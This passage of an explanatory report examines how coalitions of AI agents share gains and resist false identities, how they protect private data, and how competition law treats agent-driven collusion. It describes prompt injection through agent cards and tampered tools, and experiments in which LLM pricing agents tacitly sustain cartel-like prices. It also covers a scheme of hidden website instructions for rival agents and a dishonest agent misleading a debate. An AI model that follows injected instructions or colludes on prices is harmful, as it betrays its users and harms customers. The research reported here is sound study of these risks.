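*r* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero. Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one more perfect score would raise a typical agent's average to 90. Posting a rating typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

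Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated false identities. Without these reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid ratings left. The ERC-8004 specification warns against unfiltered averages and leaves others to build better scores from the raw records, but those scores would still depend on honest records.

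Even honest ratings would help D only a little, because most families buy a battery once in many years and have no record as group members. A deposit works without a record. *AgentValve* (2026) suggests another approach, using a network of trust to limit what a buyer can lose. If D's agent will risk at most $50 in total on everyone it knows only through one neighbour, that neighbour can't raise the limit by inventing a thousand friends. But newcomers whom nobody trusts yet, such as D, would struggle to join any group.

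An agent can also offer proof of the software it runs, which other agents need before they can rely on its published code. Secure hardware, a sealed part of a chip, can provide this proof by signing a statement of which program is running inside it. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes secure hardware as practical today but less secure than cryptographic proofs, which are still impractical for many uses. Either could prove that E's payment program releases the money on delivery, but not that E's language model will bargain sensibly. ERC-8004 includes a registry for such checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains.

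### One household that poses as two

D's agent finds one partner, household E. They would save $60 by ordering together and nothing by ordering separately, so the Shapley value gives each $30. But E enters the group twice, using two agents. One places E's order, and the other poses as a neighbour, F, and offers the driveway where the van must unload. All three households now seem necessary, so each receives $20, and E collects $40 by also taking F's share. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack.

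| Names that E uses | Share per name | E's total | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| 3 | $15 | $45 | $15 |
| 4 | $12 | $48 | $12 |

With *k* names, E receives 60*k*/(*k* + 1), which approaches $60 as *k* grows. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses the same kind of example to prove that no rule can pay every listed member exactly its Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by splitting themselves across several names. The paper is about people who sell data for training AI, but the argument applies equally to batteries.

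Under the Shapley value, the trick works only if each extra name seems necessary. If it appears that D could save $60 with either of E's two names, D gets $40 and each name gets $10, so E receives $20 in total, less than it would have received under one name. Under an equal split, however, E gets two shares of $20 even if the second name contributes nothing. If the group votes, E can also outvote D.

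One person can easily create many identities. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million agents. The researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. Some of those people may have had good reasons to run many agents, but anyone who counted each agent as an independent voice would have greatly overestimated the number of independent voices.

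### Defences and what they cost

Proof of personhood gives each person at most one root credential, and all of that person's agents must link to it. The usual evidence is an identity document, a phone number or a bank card. This would stop someone from inventing a second participant, but a household with two adults could still enter twice because each adult has a genuine credential. A group that shares savings by household would have to check addresses as well. People could also sell or lend their credentials.

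These checks exclude people who lack the right documents. They also reduce privacy, since anyone who sees the same credential in many places can track which groups a person joins. A better credential might prove only that its holder has not already joined this group, without giving a name, though somebody would still have to check each person once.

Charging for each name makes splitting less attractive. In the example, E gains $10 from its second name and $5 from its third, so a fee of just over $10 per name would deter it from adding either. But D and an honest E would together pay more than $20 to save $60. If the order saved $600, a second name would be worth $100 and the fee would no longer deter splitting. A refundable deposit costs honest members less, but with a one-in-four chance of catching E, it would have to be at least $40 to offset the $10 gain from a second name.

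The group could instead choose a rule that does not reward splitting, such as the Banzhaf value. It pays each member the average amount that member adds when every other member is equally likely to be present or absent. D and an honest E still get $30 each. If E splits in two, each name adds $60 only when the other two members are both present, which has a chance of one in four. Each name therefore gets $15, and E's total stays at $30. But D's share also falls to $15, and the remaining $15 is left unpaid. If the group scales up the shares to pay out the full $60, each name gets $20, so E collects $40 and again profits from cheating.

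Another rule treats names that seem connected as one member. Burnat and Davidson tested this on simulated data sellers who submitted copies of the same data under several names. The sellers received 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times under the new rule. Copies are fairly easy to recognise, but E's order and E's drive have nothing in common, so the group would need other evidence to connect them, such as a shared address or bank account. It might then wrongly merge two honest families who live in the same building.

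Some rules are designed for groups that cannot check identities. Sandholm, Ohta and Iwasaki helped develop the anonymity-proof core, which is meant to withstand false names, several people posing as one, and members who hide what they could contribute. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) extended the approach to the Shapley value. For a local battery order, though, the installer may be the simplest defence, because he will notice that E and F have the same address.

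### Pooling preferences without revealing them

*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes agent cards that reveal only selected facts and that nobody can link across settings. D's agent could prove that D lives in the town without giving D's address. But the same protection would help a cheat, because D's agent could not tell that E's and F's cards belong to one household.

Agents can also calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, D, E and a third household, G, want to know whether they could together afford a larger shared battery for $20,000. Their budgets are $7,000, $5,000 and $9,000, and none wants to reveal its own. Each agent splits its budget into three random parts that add up to the right figure, keeps one and privately sends one to each of the others. In thousands of dollars:

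| | Part held by D | Part held by E | Part held by G | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's budget | 12 | −8 | 3 | 7 |
| E's budget | −4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| G's budget | 2 | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| Sum that each announces | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 |

The three sums add up to $21,000, so the households can afford the battery. E has seen only one part of D's budget, which isn't enough to work out the whole. This is a simple form of multi-party computation. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single part gives no hint of the whole budget.

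The answer itself can still reveal too much. E and G could add their budgets together, subtract the sum from $21,000 and learn that D has $7,000. If E and G are really one household under two names, that household can work out D's budget even though the calculation worked correctly. This kind of privacy therefore depends on knowing who the other members are.

Private set intersection is a related method that finds the items several lists have in common, such as dates when everyone is free for an installation. ARIA is considering a contest in which agents earn points for finding such an overlap and lose points if any agent learns anything else. But an agent that pretends to be free every day will learn all of another agent's dates when the two are paired. The group could limit how many dates each agent may enter. It has no similar remedy for a household that understates its budget to pay a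 smaller share, because the method hides the figures that would expose the lie.

The households could also send their data to a program on secure hardware that returns only the answer. Secure hardware is faster than the cryptographic methods, but the households have to trust the maker of the chip. ARIA hopes that agents will be able to prove that they have deleted what they received, so that a household could show a lender its finances without leaving a permanent copy.

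### What can still leak

Bargaining reveals information even when every message is encrypted. If D's agent rejects a battery at $7,200 and accepts it at $7,000, the seller learns D's limit to within $200. D could keep its budget in a separate program that reports only whether an offer is acceptable, but the program would also need to limit the number of queries, because ten queries can narrow a $10,000 range to about $10 by halving it each time.

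Another risk is instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. A language model receives both its principal's orders and strangers' messages as text, and may mistake one for the other. Ghumare warns that even the description on an Agent Card can contain hidden instructions. Such instructions might tell D's agent to reveal its budget or recommend a certain installer. A signature does not protect the agent if the attacker is the sender, and encryption does not stop the agent from sharing a secret itself.

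Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which the harm could spread. An attacker tampers with a tool that many agents use, such as a translation service, so that it returns hidden instructions along with the translation. When one agent passes a summary to another, the instructions travel with it, and within hours agents in dozens of unconnected organisations are following them. Reid and colleagues cite successful experimental attacks through tool descriptions and through written guides to agents' skills.

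D's agent should therefore treat everything it receives as information, never as an order. It can remove text that looks like an instruction, and other software can limit what the agent may send and spend. These measures do not protect it from an ordinary persuasive lie. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive dishonest agent to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

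### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA is trying to build much of this missing infrastructure through its *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million in funding. It hopes the programme will let networks of agents help people achieve collective goals. The programme has three tracks: an Arena in which teams test their agents against each other, open-source tools, and fundamental research. The tools are meant to help agents find out what their users want, negotiate, choose a secure way to carry out an agreement and report back. The research includes a search for mathematical guarantees of security and for ways to verify events in the physical world.

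The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others, known as red teams, will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out an initial prize pool of £8 million and says agents will score points for completing tasks and for respecting security rules, such as not leaking data.

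ARIA argues that agents can work together for people only if they are aligned with their users, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with agents that have other aims. It leaves alignment and intelligence to industry and believes it can make headway on coordination "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". ARIA uses the word "trust" largely as cryptographers and security engineers do, so an agent can be untrustworthy in the everyday sense and still take part in a secure exchange.

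This has good support in narrow cases. A signature check gives the same answer however clever or honest the agent is, and the budget calculation above needs only addition. The Airlock's guarantees hold even against a malicious agent, as long as its other assumptions are true. In the chip-trading game, simple Bayesian programs achieved more of the possible gains than GPT-4o did. People also buy from strangers every day without checking whether the shopkeeper is honest, because a card company can reverse the payment. People already use imperfect agents, so waiting for perfect ones would leave those users unprotected.

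But these tools enforce only the rules that someone gives them. ARIA's first component has to turn a user's vague wishes into a precise policy, and ARIA asks how to avoid losing control if the goals are wrong. Getting the goals right is an alignment problem, so the separation is incomplete. Intelligence also matters, because a weak agent can sign a bad contract that software then enforces perfectly. The catering experiment showed that even recent models agree to deals that leave one side worse off.

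The claim is therefore most convincing when the parties can state an exact rule that software can check, such as a spending limit of $8,000, and much less convincing when D's agent has to decide whether G would be a good partner for ten years. A misaligned agent could also use better tools for its own ends. ARIA acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might form cartels against people, and its published scoring for the Arena covers tasks and security rules but not harm to outsiders. The resort hotels' agents could complete their tasks, follow the security rules and still agree on a minimum room rate.

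## Bargaining power, collusion and competition law

When the resort hotels' agents agree on a minimum room rate, travellers are worse off. Suppose a room costs $100 a night to provide, and ten travellers value a night at $110, $120 and so on up to $200. If competition pushes the price down to about $100, all ten stay. If the agents fix it at $150, only six do, and those six pay the hotels $300 more in total. The other four miss stays worth a combined $100 more to them than the rooms cost to provide, and nobody receives that $100.

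Suppose the hotels already charge $150 and the travellers' agents bargain the price down to $110. All ten can stay again, so this coalition undoes most of the harm. But if they force the price down to $90, the hotels lose money on every room and some will eventually close. Joint action is easiest to defend when it allows more worthwhile trades and hardest when it prevents them. Some agreements only move money from one side to the other, and people will judge those by who gains and who loses.

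### Tenants, landlords and small suppliers

Suppose forty tenants each pay the same landlord $1,000 a month. If one of them leaves, the landlord takes a month to find a replacement and loses $1,000. If all forty leave at once, the flats might stand empty for six months on average, which costs the landlord $6,000 per flat. By bargaining together, the tenants' agents make each tenant's threat to leave six times as strong, provided that the tenants have somewhere else to go. This is useful for countering a landlord who has been raising rents because moving is a nuisance. It is less useful if the rent barely covers the upkeep, because the landlord may then skip repairs or sell, which could harm future tenants, who have no agent in the negotiation.

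Sharing rent data among landlords' agents is harder to defend. The data can help a new landlord who would otherwise ask too much and leave a flat empty. But a landlord who can see that every competitor is holding out for $1,200 can do the same without worrying about losing tenants. Whether the sharing is defensible depends largely on how recent and detailed the data are, and on whether the software also recommends a rent.

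Small suppliers may face a single agent that buys for a large share of households. A strawberry grower has only days to sell the crop, while the buying agent can wait or go elsewhere. In some of the experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each round of delay cost the buyer 10% of the deal's value and the supplier 60%, and the buyer took up to 75.5% of the gains. Growers could improve their position by sharing a cold store, which would let them wait and also save fruit. They could also agree on a minimum price. That might be a fair response to a very large buyer, but a village shop would have to pay it too.

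### How a provider gains power nobody gave it

A giant buying agent could arise without any buyers deciding to organise. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that people who let an agent decide where to buy also give it their power to buy elsewhere. A provider that serves many people can threaten a shop with the loss of all of them, so the shop faces one negotiator even if each user gave different instructions.

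Shops then offer this provider better terms than its smaller rivals get. The better terms attract new users and some of the rivals' users, which strengthens the provider's threat further. Network scientists call this preferential attachment, because newcomers tend to join whatever already has the most connections. It typically produces a few very large hubs. Agranat and Gal expect the same among agents, and think this will eventually drive out smaller providers even if their technology is just as good. Agents that sell for many businesses could grow in the same way and raise prices for buyers.

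Agranat and Gal also argue that this power can extend across unrelated markets. A provider whose users buy both flashlights and tomatoes can bargain over both with a retailer such as Target. It might represent only 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, and still put far more pressure on Target than it could by bargaining over any one of these products alone.

Most earlier warnings about concentration in AI were about data, on the theory that companies with more users collect more data and build better products. Agranat and Gal think data is often a weaker barrier to newcomers than people assume, because newcomers can buy data or generate it artificially, and extra data eventually adds little. Their own argument would apply even if every provider had the same data and model.

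### Would a few providers really dominate?

The weakest step is the threat. If Target refused a discount but still had the best offer for many of the provider's users, the provider would have to send those users to a worse shop to carry out its threat. An agent that serves each user loyally on every purchase cannot do that, and Target would know it. Users could authorize the provider to accept a few bad purchases in return for lower prices over the year, but they would then have knowingly joined a coalition. The threat is more believable for near-identical goods, such as flashlights, as it was for the hospitals that could choose between similar drugs.

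Combining markets may also add less power than Agranat and Gal suggest. Say the provider's users bring Target a yearly profit of $4 million on flashlights, $3 million on tomatoes and $2 million on mugs. The provider could win at most $9 million in total concessions, whether it made separate threats or a combined one. Combining them does give it more flexibility. If it wants only $1 million off flashlights, it can use the rest of its leverage there to demand cheaper tomatoes. But a combined threat would be stronger only if Target found it harder to replace many customers at once, as the landlord did.

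The feedback loop depends on how quickly discounts grow with size. If a provider with 25% of shoppers gets 3% off and one with 5% gets 1% off, a household that spends $6,000 a year through its agent would save $120 by switching to the larger provider. Many households would switch, though others would stay with an agent they trust. If discounts stop growing once a provider has 10% of shoppers, several providers could survive. Smaller providers could also place joint orders to match the leader's discount. Agranat and Gal do not estimate any of these amounts.

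Easy switching between agents could speed up concentration, because users will move to whichever agent has the best discounts. It is often the first remedy suggested for dominance, since a provider that treats its users badly will lose them. Using several agents at once helps more, because no single provider then controls all of a person's purchases, but shops can limit this by deciding which agents to admit.

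Agranat and Gal also respond to the economist Joseph Harrington, who thinks it would be a mistake to condemn a provider's growth when it comes from serving users better. They reply that regulators could ban the pooling of bargaining power and keep the agents' other benefits, but they admit that the two may be hard to separate in the code. Regulators might then have to choose between allowing the pooling and banning the agents.

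Gal had earlier argued, with Niva Elkin-Koren, that buying agents can counterbalance powerful sellers. If hotels form a cartel, a provider that bargains for thousands of guests may be the best remedy. However, the provider can keep the savings. Suppose it gets $40 off each night. While it has competitors, it may have to pass on $35 to guests, but once its competitors are gone, it might pass on only $5 and keep the rest as commission. Agranat and Gal therefore want to stop any one agent from gaining so much buying or selling power, and to remove obstacles that keep new providers out.

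### Agreements, silent coordination and shared habits

Two hotels' AI agents might exchange messages and agree to charge $150, which is explicit collusion. They might instead only watch each other's prices, with each holding at $150 because it expects the other to answer any cut with a deeper one. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) calls collusion tacit when the parties use only public market information in this way.

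The hotels might also have bought the same model, which charges cost plus 50% whatever competitors do. Guests pay the same high price, but the agents are not coordinating, and each would charge $150 even if the other hotel closed. Either hotel could undercut the other and fill its rooms without retaliation. Somebody who sees only the prices cannot tell this case from tacit collusion, and most experiments with pricing agents have measured only prices and profits.

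### The first pricing experiments

The best-known early results come from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could not communicate. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and kept notes for its next turn. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about $1.93.

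Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and the agents charged more than the competitive price with both. One prompt added that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, while the other repeated that profit came first. The second prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A business owner could easily write either prompt without realising that the choice mattered.

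The agents' notes suggested that concern about price wars was keeping their prices high. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the market continue. The agent then charged substantially more, so the concern was at least part of the cause of the high prices. These experiments used GPT-4, which is now old, but an August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

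### Markets with different models

Competitors often buy their software from different companies, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences between agents make collusion much less effective. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about the other's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

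Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran eleven combinations 20 times each, for 200 periods, without communication. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The index of collusion is

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

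where *π* is the firms' average profit, *π*ᴺ is the competitive profit and *π*ᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price.

| Sellers | Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
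| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents' score was negative because they charged so much that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides, and not because they competed hard. Four Claude sellers charged 44% more than the competitive price, so a market with four sellers is not always as safe as Keppo and colleagues' results imply.

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers either. Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The market with one of each model was much less collusive, but that result is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results depended heavily on Gemini, which always opened at 3.00 and tended to keep prices high. Its competitors then charged slightly less and earned more than it did. A regulator that fined whichever firm had led prices up would often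 miss the firms that profited most.

How a firm uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents selling identical products in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the full price history could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and the prompt could miss the cause of high prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

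According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), sellers in a simulated auction colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. The survey also warns against relying on agents' written reasoning. In one study it covers, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

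### Testing whether anyone punishes a price cut

A cartel lasts only if its members lose by cheating. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 while the other three hold theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. For the cartel to last, the others must respond strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable overall. But once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about a fifth of the time.

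Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether agents punish price cuts. They copy a market mid-run, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compare its competitor's next moves in the two versions. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a competitor that also drops to 1.63 has followed 100% of the cut. Even a firm that cares only about current profit would follow 29% to 44% of it, so Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it.

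Tran and Yu trained one small model against an opponent that copied its last price, and another against an opponent that kept undercutting it. Both could earn 96% of the extra profit available to a monopolist when paired with their own copies, so profits alone would not have revealed any difference between them. When Tran and Yu forced a price cut, copies of the first model ignored it and copies of the second matched it in full. Only the second pair was enforcing its high prices, and it did so in just four of nine training runs.

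Of nine ordinary language-model pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and just two of its eight sessions ended in cartel-like prices. Some of the others appeared to follow fixed habits. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference, Qwen3-8B's prices fell from well above the monopoly level to about that level. A business could correct this kind of mistake by giving its agent better information about demand, but the same correction might help a real cartel find its most profitable price.

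Fish and colleagues observed agents lowering their prices after a competitor did, and interpreted this as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu point out that ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does. Their own experiments with forced price cuts provide better evidence, though they used simple markets and mostly small models.

Replacing one of the colluding agents may not restore competition. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two copies of GPT-6-Luna settled into collusion in three of five markets. New agents started with even higher prices, above the monopoly price, so replacing an agent ended the collusion without helping customers. Five markets are too few for a firm conclusion.

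Lee cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where only two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The software was older and simpler than a language model.

### Buying together and fixing prices

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, without considering possible benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. EU law also forbids agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. Neither system generally forbids competitors from independently charging similar prices, but Prompers, Ford and colleagues write in *Agentic AI* that such parallel conduct is hard to separate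 from illegal signalling.

Competition law usually treats joint purchasing more leniently than joint selling. In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, joint purchasing is unlikely to create market power if the members together have no more than 15% of either the market where they buy or the market where they sell. The Commission distinguishes this from a buyers' cartel, in which companies secretly agree what each will pay but negotiate separately. EU competition rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover tenants who use agents to negotiate rent for their own homes.

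The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the previous administration, leaving businesses with less guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the agencies opened a public inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace the guidelines. The inquiry covers algorithmic pricing and data sharing, among other subjects.

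A provider that bargains for a quarter of all shoppers is one company, so it can combine their purchases without an agreement with a competitor. But growers who respond by agreeing on a minimum price are competitors fixing a price, and may break the law unless they qualify for an exemption, such as those that farmers have in some countries. Agranat and Gal note that a 25% share is well below the usual threshold for treating a company as a monopolist. Even above that threshold, US law does not forbid a company from using market power that it gained fairly to drive a hard bargain.

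### RealPage and the hub of a wheel

Competitors can also coordinate through somebody they all deal with, which lawyers call hub-and-spoke collusion. The shared partner is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an understanding between the competitors is the rim. Without that understanding, each competitor may simply have bought the same service.

In the leading case on rent software, the Justice Department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to recommend rents to them and their competitors. According to the law firm Steptoe, the government argued that each landlord understood that the others were sharing data and that all of them would benefit. The government also conceded that landlords rejected the recommended rent for most new leases. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that a November 2025 settlement barred RealPage from using real-time,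 detailed pricing data.

Keppo and colleagues think their experiment supports the theory behind this case, because agents raised prices less when one of them had less data. The settlement still allows a rent tool that uses old or public figures, and such a tool could recommend high rents if many landlords bought it.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels that used the same pricing software. A federal appeals court held in August 2025 that competitors do not break the law merely because they choose the same service and prices then rise. According to Steptoe, the software relied largely on public data and the hotels did not have to follow its recommendations. Under this ruling, two hotels that independently install the same model would probably not be liable, even if the resulting prices were as high as a cartel's.

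The same reasoning makes it hard to treat a shared buying agent as the hub of a conspiracy. Its users chose it for its good deals and may not know that it pools their buying power, so Agranat and Gal think it would be wrong to punish them. The hub-and-spoke doctrine also concerns an understanding between competitors in one market, while a provider's power may come from combining purchases across several markets, such as those for tomatoes, mugs and flashlights.

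### Who answers for an agent's prices

US officials have begun to talk about prison as well as fines and settlements. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech for the Justice Department, Glad discussed where criminal liability begins. He argued that software "cannot launder collusion" and stressed the importance of an understanding between competitors, according to National Law Review's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability* (2026). MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026) reports that the department will also look at language models that act as the hub of a pricing arrangement.

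Courts have yet to test this approach. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* cites a 2015 case involving pricing algorithms, but that case ended in a plea deal and had quite different facts. The Justice Department also considered criminal charges over rental software before it chose a civil case. A speech about enforcement is a warning to companies and does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

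European guidance compares an algorithm to an employee. A company that directs and controls its pricing software is liable for what the software does, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the collusion. They also describe a new way to conspire, in which competitors hide instructions on their websites for each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Customers would see nothing unusual, but the hidden text could be good evidence of an agreement.

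Evidence is mixed on whether companies can prevent their agents from colluding by telling them not to. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. A cautious company would therefore also test its agent against likely competitors and examine the resulting prices.

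It remains unclear what to do about high prices that arise without an agreement. Regulators could require providers to test pricing agents before selling them, using both ordinary price measurements and forced price cuts like Tran and Yu's. They could also restrict the data agents receive, which Bichler and colleagues' results suggest might help. But customers benefit from comparing prices, and a rule that hid prices from sellers' agents might also hide them from buyers' agents.

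### Collective bargaining over data

Photographers, journalists and researchers who want payment from AI companies have a problem similar to the growers'. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. They fear that people will stop producing good information, and that the profits from existing information will go to the few companies that can process it on a large scale.

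Suppose an AI company needs photographs from any 60 of 100 similar archives, and a set of 60 is worth $600,000 to it. Forty archives will be left out, so the owners undercut one another and the price falls towards zero. Shapley's glove market has the same imbalance. If 41 owners bargain together, the company can find only 59 archives elsewhere and has to deal with the group. The other 59 owners benefit too and can free-ride on the group's work.

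Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to negotiate for large groups of data producers over payment, limits on how companies may use the data, and reports on what they did with it. But a group of competing archives that sets a common price looks much like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to clarify the law or create a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects conduct from prosecution if it meets stated conditions. They suggest US states might also be able to protect such groups.

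They consider two alternatives. Direct regulation of AI companies could prevent some of the harm, but they expect it to be slow, hard to coordinate between countries and vulnerable to lobbying. Freely available models could spread power more widely, but only if these models keep up with the best private ones and people without much capital can profit from them.

The case for a safe harbour is strongest when many small producers face a few very large buyers. It is weaker when the sellers include big publishers or the buyer is a start-up that cannot afford the group's price. A badly designed exemption could protect the largest AI companies from smaller rivals that cannot pay for licences. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to negotiations with large companies, requiring groups to admit new members, and forbidding them to restrict what members produce or sell elsewhere.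 Like the creators' licensing agents, the groups would also need a legal or practical way to withhold their data.

### Tools that also help cartels

Software that helps strangers cooperate can also help companies collude. Developers could soon offer neutral mediators that look for a deal between many agents, matchmakers that introduce people with compatible aims, and automated arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply. They could also offer a confidential auditor, a sealed AI system that inspects a company's records, answers an agreed question and deletes the data. Rival AI developers could use such an auditor to check that each was keeping a safety pledge, but also to enforce an agreement to stay out of each other's markets.

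Some of these tools would change the balance between small and large groups. Three hotel owners can already negotiate in person, so easier negotiation helps them less than it helps the thousands of residents in Krier's example. Secret verification, however, would help small groups such as cartels. A cartel's members often cannot tell whether one of them is giving customers private discounts, and they cannot ask a court to investigate. A confidential auditor would solve both problems without any employee learning enough to become a whistleblower. Similar tools could help a small group plan a crime or a seizure of power.

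Developers can start with tools that help the public more than conspirators. Software that interviews 300 residents and publishes the points on which they agree, for example, is of little use to a cartel. A program that finds loopholes in an association's rules can help members close them, but it is dangerous if only the chairman has it, so its developer should make it available to every member. Software that matches people by what they want requires a more difficult compromise. Making that information public would let employers and governments spy on users, but hiding everything from outsiders would let price-fixers find each other safely.

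People who favour this approach argue that somebody will build the tools anyway, and that better coordination would also help the public resist those who misuse them. The first claim is plausible for automated negotiation, which businesses will pay for. The second depends on timing, since a cartel needs only a few members to adopt a tool, while its customers may need thousands. Careful developers cannot stop the hotels from buying a secret auditor elsewhere, but they could stop their own auditors from answering questions about competitors' prices or customers, although conspirators would try to make such questions look harmless.

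## Who decides and who answers inside a coalition of agents

A coalition that harms no outsiders can still treat its own members badly. Once it can act on a decision that some members oppose, it works like a small government, and how fairly it treats its members depends heavily on how it weighs their wishes.

### Ten households and one battery

Suppose ten households on a lane have formed a coalition, and their agents are considering one large shared battery. Seven households would each save $100 a year. The other three live beside the site and would hear the fans all night, a harm equivalent to losing $300 a year each. Together, the ten households would be $200 a year worse off. With a quieter model, the harm to each of the three would fall to $200, and the group would be $100 a year better off.

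If the coalition needs unanimity, the three block both batteries. Under majority rule, either battery wins seven to three, because a vote counts the same whether the voter has $100 or $300 at stake.

Quadratic voting accounts for the strength of members' preferences. A member who casts *k* votes pays *k*² credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. If every vote is equally likely to decide the result, members do best to buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose each household buys one vote per $100 at stake. The noisy battery then loses by nine votes to seven, and the quieter one wins by seven to six.

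The coalition could also appoint an AI mediator, which hears from every agent and then chooses. If it is instructed to maximise the total gain, it accepts only the quieter battery, but if it is instructed to protect whoever would lose most, it rejects both.

Finally, the majority could be required to compensate anyone it harms. The seven would owe $900 for the noisy battery, more than the $700 they would save, so they would drop it. For the quieter battery they would owe $600, or about $86 each, which would leave each of them about $14 in savings.

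| Rule | Noisy battery | Quieter battery |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Rejected | Rejected, though the lane would gain $100 |
| Majority | Accepted, though the lane loses $200 | Accepted, and three households lose $200 each |
| Quadratic voting | Rejected | Accepted, and three households lose $200 each |
| Mediator that maximises the total | Rejected | Accepted, and three households lose $200 each |
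| Mediator that protects the worst off | Rejected | Rejected, though the lane would gain $100 |
| Majority with full compensation | Rejected | Accepted, and nobody loses |

Compensation works best here, but only if the group knows the true losses. Households that would lose $200 from the quieter battery could claim as much as $233 each, and the seven would still pay. Quadratic voting is vulnerable to collusion and false identities. If the seven agents secretly agree to buy two votes each, the noisy battery wins by 14 to nine. A household with three false identities could cast three votes for three credits instead of nine.

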